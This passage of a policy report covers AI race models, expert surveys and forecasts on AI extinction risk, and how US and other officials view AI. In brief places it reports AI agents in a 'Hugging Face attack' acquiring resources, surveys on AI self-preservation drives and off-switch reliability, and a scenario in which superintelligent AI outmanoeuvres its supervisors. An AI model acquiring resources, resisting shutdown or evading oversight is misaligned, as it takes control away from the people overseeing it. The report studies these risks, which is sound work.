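| **Skill matters little, rivals are milder** (*μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team takes risks to catch up when it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead when it sees a rival close behind. However, a leader that knows it is well ahead can be careful, which is why full information beats partial information in the second row. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find similar opposing effects among states developing a dangerous military technology. People may behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development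 in a game, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice.

Although it can be dangerous for rivals to know who is ahead, secrecy does not make races safe, because they generally need to know who has stopped. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so nobody can respond to a rival's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can watch each other and stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, provided that the danger is high enough relative to the profits. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection can still backfire when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait for the other to stop first. In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder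 to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced systems until release.

Under Jones's rule, rivalry can lead countries to accept more extinction risk. Suppose that two countries each run an AI that adds 10% to their own growth and half a percentage point to a shared extinction risk of 1% a year. Each country weighs its whole gain against only the half of the risk that it adds, so its ratio of growth to risk is 20 instead of 10. With a curvature of 2, each runs the AI for 11 years instead of the 4.5 they would choose together, and the chance of extinction rises from 4% to about 10%. If the shared risk is 2% a year, the two countries together should never start, but each acting alone would run its AI for 4.5 years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable,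 and in this example they would do so without being reckless or hostile.

Companies face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that move from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research would stretch the transition to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. These numbers are based on another group's scenario and are only illustrative. In the model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which covers audits but not speed.

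### What do the models leave out?

Jones's first model assumes that every year of use adds the same risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of keeping a powerful system in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. If most of the danger comes from training, society could stop at a reasonably safe level of capability and keep using AI for medicine. If most of it comes from use, slower development can increase the risk by prolonging exposure, unless safety research makes enough progress in the meantime. In Gan's baseline, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month race, so a pause near the end would be much more useful than one at the beginning.

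The rule also works only if *δ* is known. Suppose instead that AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 2% yearly risk. The average risk is still 1%, and with a curvature of 2 the best plan hardly changes. Society runs the AI for about five years, which raises expected utility by about 1.5%. If society could first find out which kind of AI it had, it would use the safe kind indefinitely and never use the dangerous kind, which would raise expected utility by about 8%. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth several times as much as running the AI without knowing, as long as the research didn't take too long.

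People also don't share the gains and risks equally. With the same curvature and a 1% yearly risk, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want more than 11 years of AI and accept a total risk of about 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average would refuse to start. This assumes that AI makes everyone richer at the same rate, but in the extreme growth scenario for 2030, nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. A worker whose income doesn't grow has no economic reason to accept any risk of extinction, unless AI also makes her healthier. Taxes and transfers could spread the income more evenly, but people in other countries would still face a danger they had no vote on.

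### What can an official take from them?

An official can use Jones's rule to check whether her beliefs about AI's risks and benefits are consistent. At today's value of life, AI has to add about six percentage points to annual growth to justify each percentage point of yearly extinction risk. A 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, one of the figures attributed to Hinton, is about 0.5% a year. If she accepts that figure and still thinks the risk is worth taking, she has to expect AI to add more than three points to annual growth or to save a great many lives. If AI adds only half a point, she should accept a yearly risk of at most about 1 in 1,200.

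Most decisions are about a delay or a safety rule, and for these the $10 million value of life is more useful than the stopping rule. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, delaying all of AI by a year leaves American GDP about 3.3% lower at the start of 2030, or roughly $2,800 a person over a full year. That loss is worth bearing if the delay cuts each person's chance of dying by about 0.03 percentage points. If the loss lasted ten years, the delay would have to cut that chance by about ten times as much. A policymaker would also have to count any patients who died waiting for a treatment that the delay held back.

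A policymaker can't use the models to work out how much a particular delay would reduce the risk, or to show that a country should race because its rival is racing. The race models predict that rivals will take too much risk, but each side could be better off under an agreement that both could verify.

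## Why do experts disagree about how dangerous AI is?

An official who wants a probability of catastrophe for these calculations will get very different numbers from different experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of current AI methods, who puts it at effectively zero. At least one of them is badly wrong, although both know far more about the technology than the official does.

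### What do larger groups of experts predict?

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published the results of its fourth survey in September 2026. Respondents answered in December 2024, before the Hugging Face attack and the release of most current models. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%, because some respondents gave much higher figures. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

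Most of them worried more about other risks than about extinction, though. When asked about the next 30 years, 83% reported substantial or extreme concern that AI would make false information easier to spread, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

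Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply. The group also thinks its sample has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less. Palisade Research, a non-profit, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, one of whom compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. But Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

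The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has newer forecasts about timing and impact, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

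News reports often omit the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave a one in five chance that it won't. Taking that into account, and judging by their other forecasts, AGI becomes more likely than not by around 2057. The experts were also very unsure about the timing. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, they gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065.

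The panel may be too cautious about the near term, though the evidence here is only one measure. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours on the same measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### How much does the definition of human-level AI matter?

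AI Impacts asked the researchers about two similar milestones. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the researchers' median dates were 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation.

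*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that full automation takes longer because firms also have to deploy the technology, but the definition of full automation requires only that someone could build the machines. AI Impacts is unsure why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, with customers and licences, that they can't imagine a machine doing.

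Researchers give much earlier dates when the definition is easier to meet. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said it already exists.

| What AI has to do | Who answered, and when | Median answer |
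|---|---|---|
| **A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-educated person** | 103 researchers, October 2026 | Within three to five years |
| **Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers** | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| **At least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional and at no more than five times the cost** | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
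| **Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers** | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

Definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecasts. The panel's version of AGI leaves out physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost more than a person. All of this makes it easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence, yet the panel's date is eight years later. The two groups contain different people, and the panel was also predicting what its own members would agree on. A footnote in the institute's summary also defines the panel's AGI differently, as AI that beats top human performance. Officials should therefore be wary of any claim that experts expect "human-level AI" by a particular year.

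The word "catastrophe" causes the same problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. Although this sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts result, a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and one bad hurricane can cost that much.

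### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field wanted to know which beliefs lie behind the different estimates of danger. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows seven of them. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

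| Statement | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about** | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| **Existing methods can produce AGI** | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| **Future AIs will be tools without their own goals** | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| **Catastrophic risks are overstated** | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
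| **We can always turn off AIs that behave badly** | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| **Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs** | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| **Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks** | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views of AI. People with the first view expected AI to remain a tool without its own goals, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. People with the second view expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group generally wanted AGI sooner.

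Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to think that a danger is real and that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

On average, safety researchers are only slightly more likely than the other groups to expect self-preservation drives, but they are much less likely to trust the off switch, and they think AGI is closer. However, their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. The industry figures appear to come from 14 people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported the survey.

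### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suggests that some sceptics are unworried because they don't know the research. Many respondents were unfamiliar with it. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that capable systems will seek things like self-preservation whatever their main goal. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

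But people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers, which could produce the same pattern. Safety researchers are the clearest case, because they know the vocabulary and chose the career. Judging from the percentages, about 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and four of them trusted the off switch. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, removing them would raise the share from 15% to about 21%. That would still leave a gap, but only 19 people would remain in the group.

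The link is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People can also understand the idea without knowing the term. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is a very similar idea.

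A better test is to give people something to read and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, including an essay on AI safety by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, but it's weak because only 87 people got far enough to give their views afterwards, and a short text teaches people much less than months of study would.

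A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had more effect. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after the event, which consisted of a talk on why AI might kill everyone, followed by a moderated discussion and audience questions. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

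The study had no comparison group, and Nate Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the study, is president of MIRI. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already around 50% before the talk. But the study also found that, before the talk, people who knew more about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew less. Unfamiliarity therefore can't be a general explanation for low concern, at least among people interested enough to attend.

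### What happened when sceptics and worried experts talked?

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested whether discussion would bring people's views closer together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes its 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months making and debating forecasts about catastrophes. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

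The institute followed this in 2023 with a smaller exercise, published the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It chose 11 experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for the causes of their disagreement, but neither moved far towards the other's view. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

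The two groups agreed about more than you would expect from those figures. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example by causing a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave a 40% chance. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would lead to disaster and whether people would adapt in time. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be difficult and that society would respond to warnings along the way.

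The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, averaged over both possible answers. A clear "yes" could have a much larger effect, but the sceptics thought one was unlikely.

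The agents in the Hugging Face attack acquired resources but did not avoid being shut down, so they met only part of that test. The 22 people had studied each other's arguments for weeks and still expected their best piece of short-term evidence to do little to settle their disagreement, so one incident is unlikely to unite the whole field.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

The best-known dispute of this kind began with two publications in April 2025. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will resemble electricity or the internet. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

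The two sides disagree first about how quickly people will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building a product with it and getting organisations to use the product. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. The modest business results so far are consistent with that.

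In "AI 2027", though, the most important user of AI is the company that makes it. An AI company can use a new model for research on the day training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence against the scenario. Far better evidence would be how much of the companies' own research AI can do, and whether using AI speeds that research up.

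They also disagree about how much power intelligence brings. In the scenario, superintelligent systems outplan and outmanoeuvre the people supposed to supervise them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power depends on what someone can do in the world, which also requires money, equipment, access and information that comes only from slow experiments. They doubt AI will be much better than trained people with good tools at predicting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because more thinking can't remove the limits on those tasks.

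The July attack provides some evidence for each side. Better security could have stopped the agents, which fits the argument that power comes from circumstances as well as intelligence. But nobody decided to give the agents access to Hugging Face, so people can't limit AI's power just by being careful about what they grant it.

The third dispute is about resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to strengthen defences against many possible failures, and they oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands because that creates single points of failure. Resilience works well against accidents and ordinary attackers, so it is worth the investment whichever side is right. It is less reassuring if the adversary learns faster than the defenders, as in "AI 2027", because society might not get a second chance to defend itself.

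In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*, and they agreed about a great deal. They accepted that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which may not happen this decade, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that today's AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They supported more transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to track the industry better.

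A handful of authors can't speak for everyone who shares their outlook, but the statement greatly narrows the dispute. The authors disagree mostly about whether strong AGI is near, and less about what would follow if it were. An official could act on the shared recommendations without deciding who is right, but would have to take a side when considering a halt to frontier development, because a halt would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit if AI remains a normal technology for decades.

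The group behind "AI 2027" keeps revising its forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier. One milestone the group tracks is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Since 2027 is almost here, some of this disagreement should be settled soon.

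### Which disagreements could new evidence reduce?

Evidence can help most with disputed facts, such as how much AI speeds up AI research. Field later interviewed researchers who mostly imagined the same route, from coding assistants to AI that does whole research projects, but disagreed greatly about when this would happen and how fast. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that the next few years would squeeze six years of AI progress into two, while superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects. Researchers can test for that milestone, and reaching it would apparently remove most of the gap.

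Even if experts agreed about the facts, a lot of uncertainty would remain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. If every expert gave the same median date, officials would still have to plan for a wide range of dates.

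Experts also start from different reference cases. Those who compare AI with electricity see a technology that took decades to spread and stayed under human control. Those who compare it with the arrival of a new species think of the harm humans have done to other animals. Superforecasters often start with how often an event has happened before, and human extinction has never happened. No experiment can show which comparison is correct, but evidence can make one of them harder to defend. The comparison with electricity is weaker when models conceal what they are doing, and years of failed attempts to automate research would make AI look less like a new species.

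A third cause is disagreement over who bears the burden of proof. One of Field's respondents complained that a text on AI risk had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought the biggest danger was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible. The first expects people who predict disaster to prove their case, while the second worries about what happens if nobody can prove it in time. They could draw opposite conclusions from the same inconclusive safety test. More evidence helps only if it meets both standards, which is difficult for an event that has never occurred. It would be easier to agree in advance which test results would justify delaying a model.

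Values are the hardest to change with evidence. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Yet half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If similar people answered both questions, at least one in seven saw that much risk and still didn't want to slow down. Some may care more about patients alive today than about future generations. Others may think a slowdown wouldn't work, which is a belief about facts. Asking respondents for their reasons would help to separate the two, but Portfolio's account of the survey gives only the pace they chose.

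## Which officials hold which view, and why?

Few politicians have said how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who enrolled in a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies, came close when he said that even a one in 1,000 chance of human extinction was worth worrying about. The only evidence of most officials' views is their speeches, bills and occasional survey answers, which may differ from what they privately believe.

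### Two counts of Congress

An independent analyst and a journalist have each tried to classify members of Congress by their views on AI, and their results seem to conflict.

The analyst had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements about AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how worried they were about a danger to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their position. Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members, and only about 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously. There was no obvious connection between taking AGI seriously and being liberal or conservative.

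But the members who took AGI seriously drew different conclusions from it. The analyst lists 21 of them and describes what each one worries about, which gives this count:

| | Democrats, and Bernie Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Take AGI seriously** | 11 | 10 |
| **Worry about its safety, at least to some degree** | 10 | 4 |
| **Worry mainly about losing a race with China** | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and some of the labels rest on weak evidence. One of the four Republicans, Dan Crenshaw, seems to be included because he recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023. But GPT-4o's scores for the rest of Congress show a similar pattern. Most of the members with the highest scores for concern about humanity were Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to care only about China.

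In 2026, a journalist writing for the Washington news site NOTUS found a much sharper divide between the parties. The journalist used statements and bills to classify just over 250 members of Congress as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

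Both results can be right because they measure different things. The analyst's first score measures whether a member thinks very capable AI is coming. NOTUS classed members largely by what they wanted government to do. It usually labeled members who sponsored bills with new safeguards "critical" and those who called for faster permits "positive". Republicans and Democrats disagreed about regulating business long before AI, so some of the partisan split must come from that.

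Members could also object to their labels. NOTUS emailed all of them, and 48 gave an interview or sent a statement. So many Democratic offices complained about being called critical that the reporter moved about a dozen members to "mixed". This cut the critical share of Democrats from roughly two thirds to just under 60%. Dave Min of California was one of the members moved. In April he had said he feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI, but he now wrote of "tremendous innovation that is exciting in so many ways". Only one Republican office asked for a change, to have its boss listed as very positive. The final figures therefore partly reflect how members want to appear.

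### Private answers and public speeches

A survey can reach officials who have never spoken about AI in public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and more expected it to reduce local jobs (48%) than to increase them (17%).

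Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers to most questions about AI's effects. They differed more over policy, where Democrats supported a wider range of measures, from auditing hiring software to higher corporate taxes. That gap narrowed between the two surveys, as support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

These officials seem to have disagreed much more about what government should do than about what AI will do. But their opinions may not have been very firm. About 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. People who haven't thought much about an issue can easily adopt their party's position once the party takes one.

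Party differences look larger in public debate. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work and to classify what each speaker said. Human coders who checked a sample mostly agreed with the model. In speeches that took a clear view, radical-left politicians called AI a threat to workers about 90% of the time. Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right called it an opportunity 80 to 86% of the time, and social democrats were about evenly split.

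Local American officials of both parties expected similar effects, while parliamentarians described very different ones. The two groups come from different countries and years, and the speeches are only about work. I suspect the difference is partly because speeches are meant to persuade. A politician who wants more investment in AI has good reason to talk about productivity, even if she would tell a researcher that she also expects job losses.

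The parliaments study also shows how strong the opportunity framing is in ordinary politics. Of the responses to AI that speakers proposed, 55.2% were about investing in it or helping firms adopt it, 21.8% about regulation or restriction, 20.6% about training, and only 2.3% about compensating people who lose out. Even social democrats leaned towards adoption.

Some of this language may come from the industry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found that industry witnesses promoted, and senators repeated, the beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it to serve American values. Senators tended to drop the industry's qualifications. Sam Altman, OpenAI's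 chief executive, said that his tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet, while Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

The evidence that the industry gave senators these ideas is weaker. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry but counts ten industry representatives, about half, and the paper's list assigns two professors partly to industry. In one of the best examples, an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first. Senators and executives may simply be talking about technology the way many Americans do.

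The hearings are more useful as a record of what Democrats said when they controlled the Senate. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said a pause in development was not going to happen. By September 2026 he was on the programme of a Washington rally against uncontrolled AI.

### The warnings of September 2026

That month, officials of both parties had to respond to the same warnings within a few days. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned and given up his equity. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that several current employees backed him, including Evan Hubinger. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*,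 which called on developers to pace advances in AI. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, agreed with him.

Officials could check little in Coxon's posts, because he was mostly reporting what his former colleagues believed. Officials' reactions therefore depended heavily on what they already thought about AI and the people warning them.

President Trump rejected the warnings about AI. On 13 September he said that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). The next day he called the talk of catastrophe a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (MeriTalk, *Rep. Casar*). He also argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that more restrictions would help China.

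Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had been almost as dismissive on 10 September. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes him describing a "doom loop" in which fears of unemployment, data centres and the end of humanity had merged into "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and contact with government could deal with the risks. Michael spoke before Amodei's essay appeared, so he dismissed an engineer and some of his colleagues, whereas Trump also dismissed the heads of the companies.

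David Sacks, who used to be Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow down by themselves. His argument did not depend on whether the danger was real. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed with Sacks and rejected an emergency moratorium. He said he would call the House back to vote on AI "if we had the solution", but first wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet.

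Sacks's challenge is a fair test of whether companies mean what they say, but a poor argument against rules that apply to every company, because a company's rivals may not slow down when it does.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took Coxon's warning seriously but opposed a pause. He called Coxon's words "scary as hell", according to Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, but said that China would not stop and that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American". The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that he was also drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

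Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wanted to pause advanced AI until a federal regulator was in place and to ban superintelligence. He pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had reached a nuclear arms agreement despite their differences, and called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate one on AI, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was investigating AI's "existential risk".

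Cruz and Sanders disagree mainly about China. Both found the danger credible, but Cruz thinks nobody can restrain China, while Sanders thinks a treaty could. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who was preparing the ban with Sanders, argues that a pause would slow China too because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. That is probably partly true, but the best downloadable Chinese models were only four to seven months behind at hacking when AISI compared them. Chinese developers could still overtake American ones during a long pause, even if it slowed them down.

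### Is it just party?

Party explains much of the disagreement among officials. Trump, Johnson and Cruz all opposed a pause, while most of the dozens of members of Congress who called for urgent action were Democrats. The parties are also further apart in Congress than among the public. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults, grouped by their 2024 vote, that Politico commissioned in mid-September.

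| Who answered, and what they said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local officials, 2022: government should regulate AI** | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| **Local officials, 2023: government should regulate AI** | 84% | 68% | 16 |
| **Public, 2026: AI is developing too quickly** | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| **Public, 2026: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity** | 72% | 61% | 11 |
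| **Public, 2026: pause AI development** | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| **Members of Congress, 2026: generally critical of AI** | Nearly 60% | Under 15% | About 45 |

The questions differ, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful. The gap in Congress is at least twice as large as any gap among the public.

Congress was less divided in 2024, when a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats produced 85 recommendations on AI that all 24 members supported. The parties' general attitudes to regulation can't have changed much since then, so they alone don't explain the split. One likely reason is that Congress moved from broad principles to actual rules, which are harder to agree on. Another is Trump's hands-off approach, which Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS "really set things back in Congress". Any serious bill would need Trump's signature, so Republicans who are privately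 worried have little reason to say so.

Trump can't be the whole explanation either, because parties in other countries divide along similar lines and some Republicans have broken with him. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session of Congress on AI the day after Coxon announced his resignation. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, and Steve Bannon, once a senior Trump adviser, were due to speak at the same rally as Sanders. A senior Democrat, by contrast, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

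### Jobs, committees and expertise

An official's job may matter as much as their party. Chueri and Törnberg found that politicians from governing parties were more likely than those in opposition to call AI an opportunity and to favour adoption, even after controlling for party type, country and year. Governments have to answer for the economy and often have their own AI strategies to defend. Entering government seems to affect at least what politicians say about AI, though the researchers don't claim that it changes their minds.

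The United States is a bad place to test whether officials' views on AI depend on their party or on whether they are in power, because Republicans hold the White House and both chambers of Congress. Democrats have become more critical of AI since 2023, but they also lost the Senate and the presidency in that time, so either explanation fits.

Differences within the Trump administration are more revealing, because everyone there serves the same president. Michael, who leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster, fell out with Anthropic when it demanded extra safeguards on military use. The Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain. In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic was back on good terms with the administration after a "kerfuffle". Michael replied that he was glad it had fixed its problems with the rest of the government, but that the military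 still needed AI for "all lawful purposes".

Congressional roles can push officials in the other direction. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, so he is among those expected to produce a bill, and he was drafting one even while rejecting a pause. Johnson controls what the House votes on, so he would take some of the blame if a hasty law went wrong.

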